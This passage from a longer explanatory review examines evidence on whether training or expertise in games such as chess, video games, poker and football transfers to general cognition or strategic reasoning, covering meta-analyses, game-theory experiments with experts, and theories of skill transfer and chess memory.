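Smith and Basak tested the argument more directly. They set aside genre labels, which did not predict how much people improved, and recorded seven features of each game, such as whether the player faces an active opponent. Together, these features predicted improvement better than genre did, both overall and for attention and higher-order cognition. But the features typical of strategy games did not stand out:

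- Players who faced an active opponent improved no more in higher-order cognition than players who only had to reach a target, and they improved less in attention.
- Games that can be won in several ways had no advantage. Basak's team had suggested in 2008 that this feature explained the benefits of *Rise of Nations*.
- Controlling many units at once, as a general does in *StarCraft*, went with smaller gains in higher-order cognition.

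These results are too uncertain to guide anyone's choice of game. Smith and Basak estimated the effects of seven overlapping features from only 54 training groups with higher-order outcomes. In their model, moving by fixed directions on a map instead of from the character's viewpoint adds 1.37 SD to the gain in higher-order cognition. This is more than four times the average gain, so the model has probably fitted some of the noise. Still, the analysis doesn't support the idea that facing an opponent is what makes a game good mental training.

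The word "strategy" can also mislead. Smith and Basak found that the strategy games in this research were almost all played in real time, so the research provides little evidence about slow, turn-based games such as chess. And 60% of the games they coded as strategy had no active opponent, including *Sushi-Go-Round*. Such a game trains people to juggle tasks under time pressure, which is useful but doesn't involve predicting what a rival will do. The tests of memory, attention and reasoning that players took afterwards didn't involve a rival either.

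### Pooling every kind of training

People have promoted several activities as exercise for the mind, including video games, music lessons, chess, and working-memory exercises such as the *n*-back task. Reviews of these activities have found different average effects, but those differences don't necessarily mean that some kinds of training work and others don't.

Gobet and Sala argue that much of this variation is chance. Chance can produce a convincing pattern, as it did in the 30 simulated studies of job satisfaction described earlier. All 19 significant correlations came from the 23 studies of younger workers, so a reader could easily have concluded that commitment to an employer grows for ten years and then levels off.

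Real training studies are just as small, with about 20 people in a typical group, according to the 2019 second-order meta-analysis by Sala and colleagues. If the true effect of some training were 0.12 SD, most results from studies of that size would fall between −0.5 and 0.7 SD, so an advocate and a skeptic could each cite many supporting studies. Researchers would need about 175 people in each group to reliably detect even an effect of 0.3 SD, and almost no one has run a study that large.

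Sala and colleagues therefore pooled the results of 14 meta-analyses, which included 332 samples and 21,968 participants. They chose the meta-analyses so that no sample would count twice for the same outcome, and every study had to meet the same entry requirements as the chess studies. Four of the meta-analyses measured near transfer, from working-memory training to other memory tests. The other ten, with 233 samples, measured far transfer from six kinds of activity.

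People who trained their working memory also improved on other memory tests, which is called near transfer. The gain was 0.30 SD, or 0.19 SD after the researchers limited the comparison to active control groups and corrected for publication bias. This need not mean that their memory had become more powerful. In a 1982 experiment that Sala, Tatlidil and Gobet recount, a student practised repeating strings of digits for 44 weeks and increased the number he could repeat from 7 to 82, but his memory for consonants didn't improve.

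For far transfer, the ten averages ranged from 0.04 SD for video games in older adults to 0.19 SD for music lessons, with an overall mean of 0.12. To find out whether these differences meant anything, Sala and colleagues made three calculations:

1. They worked out how much the ten averages would differ by chance if every kind of training had the same effect. Each average comes from a limited number of studies, so it has a margin of error. The expected variance was 0.00235, which is a standard deviation of about 0.05.
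2. They measured how much the averages actually differed. The variance was 0.00129, a standard deviation of about 0.04.
3. They subtracted the first from the second to estimate the true variance. The result was below zero, so they set it to zero.

The averages differed slightly less than chance alone would predict. These data give no reason to think that music works better than chess or chess better than *Tetris*, and the best estimate for each is the common mean.

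Sala and colleagues then repeated the analysis using only studies with active control groups, first without correcting for publication bias and then with the correction.

| Training | Samples | Average effect (SD) | Samples with active control groups | Effect against active control groups | Same, after bias correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory, typically developing children | 25 | 0.13 | 15 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
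| Working memory, children with learning disabilities | 18 | 0.12 | 12 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Working memory, adults | 44 | 0.12 | 27 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Working memory, older adults | 32 | 0.13 | 16 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Action video games, adults | 32 | 0.08 | 25 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Other video games, adults | 16 | 0.15 | 6 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Video games, older adults | 10 | 0.04 | 4 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Music, children | 36 | 0.19 | 18 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
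| Chess, children | 9 | 0.13 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Games with physical exercise, older adults | 11 | 0.15 | 8 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| All | 233 | 0.12 | 134 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Sala and colleagues sum up the debate in "a single number: zero". The last column is less conclusive than it looks, because the near-perfect agreement among its ten estimates is partly a product of how they were chosen. Sala and colleagues had several correction methods to choose from, and when the main one showed no sign of an effect, they generally took whichever estimate was closest to zero. Estimates chosen this way are bound to agree with one another. These differ by about 0.012 SD, when chance alone should have made them differ by about 0.055 SD. This didn't always help the skeptics' case, since for action games it meant replacing an absurd estimate of −0.43 SD with −0.01.

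The column before it doesn't depend on that choice and supports nearly the same conclusion. The average effect against active control groups is 0.04 SD, and the kinds of training still differ by no more than chance would produce. When Sala and colleagues pooled the 134 samples directly, they got 0.03 SD (0.00 to 0.07), and the top of that range is only about one IQ point.

The corrected estimate for chess rests on three samples. Before correction, their confidence interval ran from −0.15 to 0.25 SD, so on their own they are compatible with a worthwhile benefit. The evidence against such a benefit in this analysis comes mostly from results for other kinds of training. Applying those results to chess assumes that it works the same way, and three samples are too few to test that well.

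### The critics

Au and colleagues would object to leaving out the studies with passive control groups. Part of the dispute is over what counts as an active control group. Gobet and Sala point out that many reviews count a group as active even if its task is undemanding. Such groups would perform much like passive ones, so a review that includes them will tend to find no difference between active and passive controls.

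The table partly supports each side. With active control groups, the effect of music fell from 0.19 to 0.03 SD, but the effect of action games didn't fall at all. For working-memory training, Gobet and Sala put the placebo effect at 0.15 to 0.20 SD at most. But by their own reasoning, differences between single rows are weak evidence. The overall drop, from 0.12 to 0.04 SD, is better supported because it is based on many more samples.

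The choice of control group also matters less than the intensity of the debate suggests. Even if Au and colleagues are right that passive control groups are good enough, the average far-transfer effect is small: 0.12 SD, or slightly under two IQ points, before correcting for publication bias and 0.04 SD after.

Green and 47 other researchers raised a more basic objection in a 2019 paper that Gobet and Sala discuss. They think it makes little sense to ask whether "brain training" works, because programs differ and will affect different abilities. Similarly, an average over many drugs wouldn't tell a doctor whether one of them cures malaria. Green and his colleagues also argue that studies of brain training use such varied methods that comparing them, even through meta-analysis, is difficult or impossible.

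Gobet and Sala answer that this is a testable assumption. If some programs worked and others didn't, the results would vary by more than chance, and they don't. This is a good answer to the claim that the field contains a mixture of successes and failures, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who says their own program is the exception. But the test is weak for programs with few studies. About half of the 233 samples come from working-memory training, and a program with only a handful of studies could have a real effect without noticeably increasing the overall variance. The analysis also leaves out commercial brain-training programs such as Lumosity, although Gobet and Sala say that none of them has shown convincing far transfer.

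Other researchers suggest that training helps some people and not others. They note that the people who improve most at the training task also tend to improve most on other tests. Gobet and Sala reply that this correlation can arise without any effect of training, for instance if some people were more alert on the day of the second test. They add that if the average effect is zero and some people benefit, training must make others worse, which they consider absurd. The first reply is right, but the second holds only if the average is exactly zero, which the data can't show. With an average of 0.04 SD, one person in ten could gain 0.4 SD while everyone else stayed the same. To show that such people exist, researchers would have to predict who will benefit and then test those people against a control group.

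The reviews published since 2022 have not overturned Gobet and Sala's conclusion. Smith and Basak didn't subtract the control groups' gains, and Zhao and colleagues found only a small improvement in their trials, most clearly in memory. Gobet and Sala want researchers to stop looking for far transfer and study near transfer instead. That advice makes sense for short courses in a single activity. Even many more studies of such courses are unlikely to change the conclusion unless they are much larger than past ones.

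### Years of training

Almost all of these experiments lasted for weeks or months, so they leave open whether practicing for years would do more, as it does for chess. Twin studies can cover longer periods of practice. Mosing and colleagues (2016) compared people who had trained in music with their twins who had not. Sala, Tatlidil and Gobet report that the musical twins did not have higher IQs. Twins share a family background and much or all of their genes, so this comparison removes many of the differences that usually separate musicians from other people. It isn't an experiment, because something must have led one twin to music and not the other, but it makes a large benefit from long practice less likely.

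Schooling is a better candidate for improving general mental ability. Sala and colleagues acknowledge that education has a modest but fairly consistent effect on it. They argue that if years of demanding schoolwork do so little, a few weeks of training can't be expected to do much. The argument is sound, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that the lack of far transfer is an "invariant of human cognition". Unlike a chess course or a video game, school lasts for years and covers many subjects, and either difference could explain why it has an effect.

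## Do expert players reason better in strategic situations outside their game?

Economists have tested strategic ability more directly than the training studies did. They recruited people who were already expert at chess, Go, poker or football, had them play an unfamiliar game, usually for money, and compared their choices with those of other people or with the solution that game theory gives. These experiments can show whether experts have an advantage and whether they reuse a skill when a new game has a logic they know. Like any comparison of experts with other people, though, they can't show that years of play caused the advantage.

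### The centipede game

In the centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to stop or pass. The money on the table doubles with each pass, and a player who stops takes four fifths of it. If nobody stops in six turns, the game ends and White, who moved first, gets the larger share.

| Turn | Who decides | White gets if the game stops here | Black gets if the game stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
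| 1 | White | $4 | $1 |
| 2 | Black | $2 | $8 |
| 3 | White | $16 | $4 |
| 4 | Black | $8 | $32 |
| 5 | White | $64 | $16 |
| 6 | Black | $32 | $128 |
| Nobody stops | | $256 | $64 |

Backward induction starts from turn 6. Black gets $128 by stopping there and $64 by passing, so Black should stop. White can foresee this on turn 5, so White should stop and take $64 rather than end up with $32. Black should therefore stop on turn 4, taking $32 instead of $16, and the same reasoning applies on turns 3 and 2. So White should stop on turn 1 and take $4, although the players could have shared $320. This is the game's equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing only their own plan.

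Most people don't play this way, but in *Field Centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) found that 69% of highly ranked chess players who moved first in a single game stopped immediately. The teaching page *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (causal-methods, 2020) breaks down the original data from 211 pairs. All 26 grandmasters who moved first stopped at once, as did 76% of the International Masters (one title below) and 73% of the Federation Masters, compared with only 7.5% of students. Palacios-Huerta and Volij concluded that backward induction is second nature to expert chess players.

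In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) repeated the experiment with 206 players at two American tournaments and got almost the opposite result. The first player stopped immediately in 3.9% of the games, and none of the 16 grandmasters who moved first did so. Nearly 45% of the games reached turn 5.

Differences in design explain little of this gap. Levitt and colleagues copied the earlier experiment as closely as they could, with the same payoffs and chess players as opponents. Their players also played two rounds of another game with the same partner, but that can't be the reason, because only 1.9% of the pairs who played the centipede game first stopped at the first move.

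The two groups of chess players may have expected different things from their opponents. Suppose White passes on turn 1 and plans to stop on turn 3. She will get $16 if Black passes on turn 2 and $2 if Black stops. On average, this is better than stopping at once for $4 if the chance that Black will pass is more than one in seven. In the American tournaments, only about one game in ten ended on turn 2, and White earned an average of $44.85 after passing on turn 1. A grandmaster who stopped at once would have given up about $40. But if nearly everyone stops at the first chance, as the Spanish grandmasters did, stopping is the right choice.

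Nobody measured these expectations, but in another part of their study Palacios-Huerta and Volij found that players' choices depended on their opponent. When students played against chess players instead of each other, games ended on the first turn ten times as often. Chess players stopped on the first turn less often against students than against other chess players. A person's ability to reason backward doesn't change with the opponent, so something else must have affected these choices.

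Some players also wanted to be generous. On turn 6, Black has no further moves to predict and chooses between $128 and $64. Yet 37% of the players who got that far in the American experiment passed, giving up $64. One grandmaster, who guessed that his opponent was another player at the tournament, explained, "this man is my friend. I can trust him. I will continue."

A player can therefore pass because she can't reason backward, because she expects her opponent to pass, or because she wants both of them to do better. A pass doesn't reveal which reason she had, so the game is a poor test of reasoning. The 100% result for grandmasters is still striking, but given the American experiment, it can't support a general claim that chess experts carry backward induction into new games.

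Professional Go players provide another reason not to treat stopping early in the centipede game as a sign of good reasoning. Baghestanian and Frey (2016), in *GO figure*, had them play the centipede game and several other games once each, and measured their analytic skill separately. According to Frey's summary on his website, enfascination (*Paper on Go experts in Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Economics*), players with higher Go rankings cooperated less, but players who were better at logic puzzles cooperated more. If stopping early in games like the centipede depended mainly on working out the logic, the best logic-puzzle solvers should have cooperated least.

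### The race to 100

Levitt, List and Sadoff's other game, the race to 100, is a cleaner test. Two players take turns adding a whole number from 1 to 9 to a running total that starts at zero. Whoever brings the total to exactly 100 wins $10, and the other player gets nothing. Since there is nothing to share, generosity and trust should not affect the result. Expectations about the opponent don't matter either, because a player in a winning position can win whatever the opponent does.

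The solution again starts from the end. A player who brings the total to 90 is sure to win, because the opponent must then bring it to between 91 and 99, and she can add the rest to reach 100. To be sure of reaching 90, she must first reach 80, and the same reasoning leads back to 70, 60 and so on down to 10. White can't reach 10 on the first move, but Black always can on the next. Black therefore wins by answering each number with the one that makes the pair add up to 10, such as a 7 after a 3.

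Levitt and colleagues also used a version in which players choose from 1 to 10. A player can now reply to any move with one that brings the pair's total to 11, so the key sums, counting down from 100, are 89, 78, 67, 56, 45, 34, 23, 12 and 1. White can guarantee a win by starting with 1. In general, if players may add any number up to *k*, the key sums are 100 minus the multiples of *k* + 1. The earlier example of backward induction, taking matches from a pile, has the same structure, but each pair of moves totals four instead of 10 or 11.

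| | Numbers from 1 to 9 | Numbers from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Key sums | 10, 20, 30 … 90 | 1, 12, 23 … 89 |
| Player who can force a win | Black | White |
| Games solved at the first key sum | 57.3% | 12.6% |
| Games solved by the second key sum | about two thirds | about 20% |

Levitt and colleagues counted a game as solved from the point where one player reached a key sum and made no mistakes afterward. In the version with numbers up to 9, nearly 60% of pairs solved the game as early as possible, which takes ten steps of backward reasoning. Many chess players can evidently reason backward in a game that looks nothing like chess.

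The other version, with numbers up to 10, requires the same reasoning, but pairs did much worse. Only 12.6% solved it at the first key sum, and nearly two thirds didn't solve it until the total had reached 78 or more. Levitt and colleagues suggest that the round numbers in the easier version revealed the answer. A player who sees an opponent land on 60, 70 and 80 will notice a pattern, while 56, 67 and 78 don't stand out. If so, some of the pairs who did well in the first version had spotted a pattern and would not have found the solution by reasoning alone.

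Strength at chess made little difference. In the easier version of the game, 39% of all players and 50% of grandmasters found the solution at their first chance. Grandmasters who missed that chance did poorly afterwards. In the harder version, grandmasters were somewhat better than other players at finding an early solution, but the evidence for a difference was weak.

It is also unclear whether chess players do better at this game than other people, because Levitt and colleagues tested only chess players. They cite an experiment by Dufwenberg, Sundaram and Butler in which 14% of players solved a related game on the first move, close to the chess players' 12.6%. That game required six steps of reasoning instead of ten, so the chess players may have been somewhat better. To find out, researchers would have to give the same race to students or to people with similar education who don't play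 chess.

The order of the games also affected how well players did. Players who had already tried the version with numbers up to 9 did better at the other one. They solved nearly 30% of those games by the time the total reached 12, about twice the rate of players who had not. This looks like near transfer between two almost identical games. But among pairs who played the centipede game first, 5.9% solved the harder race on the first move, compared with 20.2% of pairs who played the races first. Levitt and colleagues think the centipede game may have made players think of cooperation, though the players may also have been tired.

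Success in the races did not predict choices in the centipede game. Fifteen players made no mistakes in either race, so they could reason backward. Yet in the centipede game they took none of their ten chances to stop on the first turn, and only 17% of their chances over all turns. The players who had solved neither race until the last key sum passed about as often. This is the best evidence that the American chess players' refusal to stop had little to do with an inability to work out the equilibrium.

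### Guessing what others will guess

Backward induction is only one part of strategic ability. In the race to 100, a player doesn't need to know anything about her opponent, but in many real situations the hard part is predicting other people. John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper contest in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will find prettiest. A reader who chooses the faces she likes best will often lose, and so will an investor who ignores what other investors are about to do.

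Economists test strategic reasoning with a guessing game in which everyone chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest* (Bühren and Frank, 2009) describes an online version played by readers of a chess news site.

The equilibrium is 0. The average can't be more than 100, so the target, which is two thirds of the average, can't be more than 66.7, and there is no point in guessing higher. If nobody does, the target can't be more than 44.4. If everyone sees that as well, the target can't be more than 29.6, and each further step cuts the limit by another third until only 0 is left. If everyone guesses 0, nobody has a reason to change.

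A good player will still usually avoid 0, because it wins only if nearly everyone else has followed the same argument to the end. It is better to estimate how far other people will follow it. Someone who expects random guesses averaging 50 should choose 33.3, and someone who expects most people to choose 33.3 should choose 22.2. Two of the three winners reasoned roughly like this and guessed just under 21.5. The third had tried the question on several groups, including mathematics classes, before he answered.

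The chess players' average guess was 32.2, which made the winning target 21.5, well within the usual range. In the earliest experiment that Bühren and Frank cite, the target was 24.5. It was 14.7 and 12.6 in two contests run by a magazine and a newspaper, where readers had more time.

The 28 grandmasters guessed 33.0 on average, slightly higher than everyone else. Bühren and Frank thought strong chess players might have guessed high because they saw the equilibrium but correctly predicted that others would not, so they also looked at how close the guesses came to the target. The grandmasters were not noticeably closer. Across the whole sample, a rating 333 points higher went with a guess only one number closer, and 333 points is more than the gap between a strong club player, at about 1,800, and an untitled player at 2,100.

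In a second round, Bühren and Frank announced the target from the first round and matched people only with others of similar strength. Guesses usually fall when people play again, but the stronger chess players lowered theirs less than the weaker ones did. *Chess players' performance beyond 64 squares* (Bühren and Frank, 2010), a later paper on the experiment, reported that grandmasters behaved much like other people even when playing only opponents of about their own strength. This makes it harder to argue that grandmasters understood the game perfectly and were only allowing for weak opponents, although a grandmaster could still doubt that other grandmasters would choose 0.

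The guessing game is a better test than the centipede game in one respect, because every participant was trying to get as close as possible to the same target and the researchers could measure how well each one did. But people played online for small prizes, and few of them were grandmasters. A grandmaster may have thought less carefully about a guess that could win a voucher from a chess website than about a game with money at stake. The results still fit poorly with the idea that chess experts are generally good at predicting other people. Bühren and Frank had not expected much carry-over, because chess players rely heavily on patterns they have learned from chess.

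### Being unpredictable

In other strategic situations, the best plan is to be unpredictable. If a footballer always kicks penalties to the left, the goalkeeper knows which way to dive. He should mix left and right so that the goalkeeper does no better by guessing one side than the other, and the order of his kicks should follow no pattern. Game theorists call such a plan a mixed strategy.

A card game that Levitt, List and Reiley call Four-Card Barry shows how to find the right mixture. Anna and Ben each lay down a diamond, heart, club or spade at the same time. Anna wins if both cards are diamonds, or if neither is a diamond and the suits differ. Ben wins otherwise. In equilibrium, both play diamonds 40% of the time and each other suit 20% of the time. If Anna does this, Ben wins 60% of the time whatever he plays. His diamond wins whenever she plays another suit, which is 60% of the time.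 His heart wins against her diamond (40%) and her heart (20%), which also adds up to 60%.

If Anna plays diamonds half the time and divides the rest equally, Ben can take advantage of her by no longer playing diamonds. His diamond now wins only 50% of the time, while his heart wins 67% of the time. Anna can prevent this by playing the equilibrium mixture.

Professional footballers seem to mix their choices well in penalty kicks. *Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) analysed real penalties and found that players were equally successful with each of their options and that their earlier choices did not help predict the next one. The question is whether they can do the same in an unfamiliar game.

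Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008), in *Experientia docet*, concluded that professional footballers transferred their skill from the field to the laboratory. The footballers played two games, one structured like a penalty kick and the other like Four-Card Barry, which none of them had seen before. They played very close to equilibrium in both, while college students did not. In the four-card game, the professionals played the four cards 39.8%, 20.0%, 19.8% and 20.4% of the time overall.

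Levitt, List and Reiley (2009), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, tested this with other experts and found little sign of transfer. They recruited 130 poker players at the 2006 World Series of Poker, 11 of whom had won a major title, as well as professional bridge players, 32 people from American soccer clubs, nearly all professional players, and 46 students. The poker players should have had the best chance of showing transfer, since they must bluff unpredictably to earn a living, while bridge players have almost no reason to randomize.

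The poker players came no closer to equilibrium than the bridge players or the students. In a game with two cards, the equilibrium was for everyone to play red 67% of the time, but students played it 61% of the time and poker players only 56%. In Four-Card Barry, each group's overall shares were close to the prediction, but many individuals were far from it. Among the footballers, 63% of those in one of the two roles were off by more than 10 percentage points.

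As in the guessing game, a player might reasonably deviate from equilibrium because she expects other people to play badly and wants to exploit their mistakes. To rule this out, Levitt and colleagues had 21 of the poker players face a computer that started with the equilibrium mixture and then learned to exploit any departure from it by the player. They told the players this in advance, but the players still did not use the equilibrium mixture.

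Another 13 poker players faced a computer that chose each card equally often. They could have won 62.5% of the rounds of Four-Card Barry by always playing diamonds in one role and never in the other. They won 57.5%, so they noticed some of the weakness. In the two-card game they won 50.9%, when they could have won 75%. These results are stronger evidence against transfer than the failure to randomize, because finding and exploiting an opponent's weakness is a large part of what poker professionals do.

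The footballers apparently didn't see what the card game had to do with football. Levitt and colleagues asked 12 of them whether it reminded them of any other game, and none mentioned penalty kicks. When the other 20 were asked directly about penalties, five said the two were comparable, nine said somewhat comparable, and the rest saw no connection or had thought of it only when asked. People who had learned the Tower of Hanoi puzzle also missed its link to the disguised version until someone pointed it out. Levitt and colleagues did not test whether a hint would have helped the footballers.

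Some of the American footballers may also have had no such skill to transfer. Few professionals ever take a penalty in a match, and 44% of the players said they would always kick to the same place or follow some other fixed plan. The experiments differed in other ways too. The Americans played 75 rounds in each role instead of 200 in one, they played in locker rooms, and their opponents were teammates. Levitt and colleagues don't know which of these differences, if any, explains the gap.

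Wooders (2010), in *Does Experience Teach?*, reanalysed the data behind the original result and found that the first group of professionals had not been choosing at random. A player who used a card too often in the first half tended to use it too rarely in the second. The players' overall shares were also closer to the equilibrium than random play should produce. Over 200 rounds, someone who plays diamonds at random 40% of the time will miss that share by more than five percentage points about one time in seven. Levitt and colleagues counted no professionals who missed by that much in the two-card game, where random play should vary by about the same amount.

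The players acted as if they were keeping a running tally and correcting it. A player who does this can hit the right average and still be predictable, because an opponent who also keeps count will know which card is due. Wooders found that the students, whom the original study had presented as poor players, were closer to the theory in all these respects, so even the strongest evidence for transfer is doubtful.

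### Poker players at a simplified poker

In the games so far, the experts had no hint that their skill might be useful. In *Blind Stealing*, Van Essen and Wooders (2013) tried to make transfer as likely as possible by using a small version of poker with the usual poker terms. They compared 34 students who had played poker for more than four years on average, much of it online, with 42 students who had no such experience.

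The deck has one ace and three kings, and each player gets one card. One player, the small blind, puts in 1 chip, and the other, the big blind, puts in 2. The small blind then either folds, which gives the pot to the opponent, or bets 3 more chips. If the small blind bets, the big blind either folds or adds 2 chips to call. After a call, an ace wins all 8 chips, and two kings split them.

A player with an ace should always bet or call, so the only real decisions are with a king:

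- The small blind should bluff half the time. A call costs 2 chips. It gains 2 if the small blind has a king and loses 2 if the small blind has the ace, so the big blind breaks even when the two are equally likely. When the big blind has a king, the small blind holds the ace one third of the time and another king two thirds of the time. If the small blind bets with half of those kings, aces and kings are equally common among the bets.
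- The big blind should call three quarters of the time. A bluff loses 3 chips against the ace, gains 1 against a king that calls and gains 3 against a king that folds. If kings call three quarters of the time, a bluff gains 1.5 chips on average against a king. Kings are twice as likely as the ace, so the gains and losses cancel out.

Each pair played 200 hands for a chance at a $50 prize.

| | Equilibrium | Poker players, hands 1–100 | Other students, hands 1–100 | Poker players, hands 101–200 | Other students, hands 101–200 |
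|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bets with a king | 50% | 65.5% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 65.3% |
| Calls with a king | 75% | 73.3% | 79.9% | 75.3% | 77.0% |

The poker players, who had four years of experience, started closer to equilibrium, particularly when deciding whether to call. But they still bluffed far too often and did not improve. By the second half, after the first hundred hands of this small game, the other students had nearly caught up on average.

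Averages leave out part of the difference between the groups. Even in the second half, the inexperienced students' habits varied more, and several of these students were easy to exploit. Over the whole match, three of them always bet when they held a king as the small blind and four always called with a king as the big blind, while only one poker player followed a fixed rule of this kind. Poker experience therefore seems to have had some lasting value, though people who take up poker may already be better at such games.

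Van Essen and Wooders also found that poker players carried habits from online play into the experiment. They obtained records of real online games for 16 of the players. Those who put money into the pot more often online also bluffed more often in the experiment. The sample is small, and one of the two tests of the link was only borderline significant. The habit also isn't evidence of better strategy, because the equilibrium is the same for every player and people were already bluffing too much.

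This experiment is fairly consistent with the one at the World Series of Poker. The online players were much less accomplished than the professionals, but they showed a modest advantage in a game that looked like poker, while the professionals showed none in an abstract card game. Van Essen and Wooders cite a similar result from an experiment in China by Cooper and colleagues. Describing a strategic problem in realistic terms helped managers learn to play it more strategically but made little difference to students. The managers seem to have drawn on their experience once the problem resembled their work.

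### Decisions outside games

None of these experiments studied expert players in business, investing, negotiation or military command, so they bear only indirectly on the old suggestion that chess makes people better strategists in politics or business. Van Essen and Wooders think it plausible that behavior learned in one real setting carries over to others, since it carried over from online poker to their laboratory, but they leave this to future research. Their result gives limited support for the idea because the laboratory game used the rules and vocabulary of poker, which most people wouldn't connect with something like a salary negotiation.

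Chess tournaments involve some real bargaining. According to Levitt and colleagues, players near the end of a tournament often agree to a draw before the game when it suits them both. Some also agree to split their prize money 60–40 between winner and loser, which reduces the risk for both. Levitt and colleagues suggest that this custom may explain why the Americans cooperated so readily in the centipede game. The evidence is anecdotal, and it shows that chess players make deals but not that they get better terms than other people would.

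Following grandmasters' careers would not settle whether chess had improved their judgment, because the same ability might make someone good at both chess and investing. A more informative study would have expert players and other people with similar education and test scores negotiate a realistic contract. Researchers could tell half of the experts beforehand how the negotiation resembles their game, and not mention games to anyone else. If only the experts who were told did better than the non-experts, the experts would have a useful skill that they don't think to apply on their own.

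## Why does skill at a game mostly stay with that game?

Results like these fit what psychologists now call common-elements theory, the idea that practice carries over only where two tasks share elements. Thorndike and Woodworth drew this conclusion from their word-marking experiments. It implies, for example, that people learn French faster after Latin only because the two languages have many similar words.

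The theory explains nothing unless someone can say in advance what the components are. The National Research Council warns in a chapter also called *Transfer* that a researcher who sees transfer and then infers that the tasks must have had something in common is arguing in a circle. How similar two tasks look is also a poor guide to what they share, as two experiments in the chapter show. In one, people who spoke English and German repeated a new sentence 12 times, as fast as they could, until it took them about two seconds. They could then say it just as fast in the other language, although their mouths had to make quite different movements. In the other, people spent 12 sessions checking sums such as A + 2 = C. At first they seemed to count through the alphabet, at about half a second per letter, and by the end they took less than a tenth of that. When they did the same task with ten new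 letters, they slowed down almost to where they had started, because they had mostly memorized the answers to the old sums.

### Counting the shared parts

In the 1980s, Singley and Anderson found a way to count the components of a skill by describing it as a set of if-then rules, such as "if the next correction is on another line, move to that line". They wrote 107 rules that could simulate a person using three text-editing programs. Some rules applied to all three programs and others to only one or two. People should learn a new program faster the more rules it shares with one they already know.

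*The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills* (Taatgen, 2013) describes an experiment with three text editors, in which students from a secretarial school practised for three hours a day over six days. Two of the editors, ED and EDT, showed one line of text at a time and needed typed commands. The third, Emacs, showed a whole page and let the user move a cursor around it.

Students who started with ED took 115 seconds per correction on the first day. Those who switched to ED after two days on EDT took 46 seconds, compared with 44 seconds by then for those who had used ED all along. Practice on EDT therefore gave (115 − 46) ÷ (115 − 44), or 97%, of the benefit of practising ED. The table gives the same measure for the time students spent planning each correction, separately for finding the right line and for changing it.

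| Switch | Stage | Observed transfer | Singley and Anderson's prediction | Taatgen's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED to EDT | Finding the line | 87% | 68% | 81% |
| EDT to ED | Finding the line | 91% | 75% | 90% |
| ED or EDT to Emacs | Finding the line | 61% | 39% | 66% |
| ED to EDT | Changing the line | 105% | 90% | 90% |
| EDT to ED | Changing the line | 99% | 85% | 92% |
| ED or EDT to Emacs | Changing the line | 62% | 27% | 57% |

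Singley and Anderson correctly predicted more transfer between the two similar programs than from either of them to Emacs. But the students transferred about twice as much to Emacs as the shared rules implied.

Taatgen thinks this is because the rules were too large. He divides each one into elementary steps, such as comparing two items or copying one into memory, and most of these steps are not specific to any program. Very different tasks can share whole sequences of steps. For example, someone who counts from two to four retrieves the next number, checks whether it is the last one, and repeats. Someone working out whether a canary is an animal does much the same, going from canary to bird and from bird to animal.

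Taatgen's model fits the results better, but it also exposes a weakness in the theory. The predicted amount of transfer depends on how finely the theorist divides the skill, and if the pieces are small enough, any two tasks will share some. The model does limit transfer, because with practice it combines the general steps into rules that work only for the trained task, so a shrinking share of what a person learns is useful elsewhere. Taatgen cites some experiments with this pattern but calls the evidence limited. Sala and Gobet expect the same pattern in chess players.

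### What a chess expert has learned

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters considered no more moves than weaker players, and perhaps fewer. Good moves occurred to the masters quickly, while weaker players spent much of their time analysing bad ones. The masters' advantage therefore did not come from a habit of thoroughness, which might have been useful in many places outside chess.

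In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) gave a master, a good club player and a beginner five seconds to look at each position from the middle of a real game, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board. The players then rebuilt the position from memory. On average, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were scrambled at random, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. The master's advantage therefore did not come from a better general memory.

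Chase and Simon explained this with chunks, familiar patterns that a player stores in memory as single units. A person can hold only a few items in mind at once, perhaps five. For a beginner each item is one piece, but for a master it may be a group of four or five pieces that attack or defend one another, so five items can cover most of the board. The players' timing supported this idea, because they tended to put down related pieces in quick succession and then pause before the next group.

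An experiment with three players is weak evidence, and later work has corrected one of its results. In *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, Sala and Gobet (2016) pooled studies from several fields and found that experts remember scrambled material somewhat better than novices. This fits chunking theory, because scrambled material still contains a few familiar groups by chance.

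Other results forced a larger change to chunking theory. *Five Seconds or Sixty?* lists several. For example, masters can remember a number of boards shown one after another, and an unrelated task between seeing a position and recalling it hardly disturbs their memory. Neither should be possible if they hold everything in a short-term memory with room for a few chunks. Researchers therefore extended chunking theory into template theory, which holds that patterns a player meets often grow into templates, larger structures in long-term memory with open places for the details of the current position. Templates would let a master store most of a position almost at once.

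These patterns also guide a player's choice of move. According to Gobet and Campitelli's *Intelligence and chess* (2002), becoming an expert requires more than 100,000 patterns, linked to plans, tactics and possible moves. When a master recognizes a pattern, a few promising moves come to mind, and she looks ahead only from those. Even grandmasters rarely examine more than a hundred moves before choosing one. A master therefore looks ahead well largely because she knows from chess which moves to examine, and that knowledge doesn't guide her in a salary negotiation.

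Some researchers think this account leaves out abstract knowledge. *Knowledge is still power*, an article from the Psychonomic Society, describes Lane and Chang's argument that experts also remember positions through concepts. One example is the "bad bishop", a bishop stuck behind pawns on squares of its own color. Two positions can both contain a bad bishop without sharing any visible pattern. If Lane and Chang are right, experts' knowledge is more flexible than a store of patterns, but a concept like this still applies only to chess.

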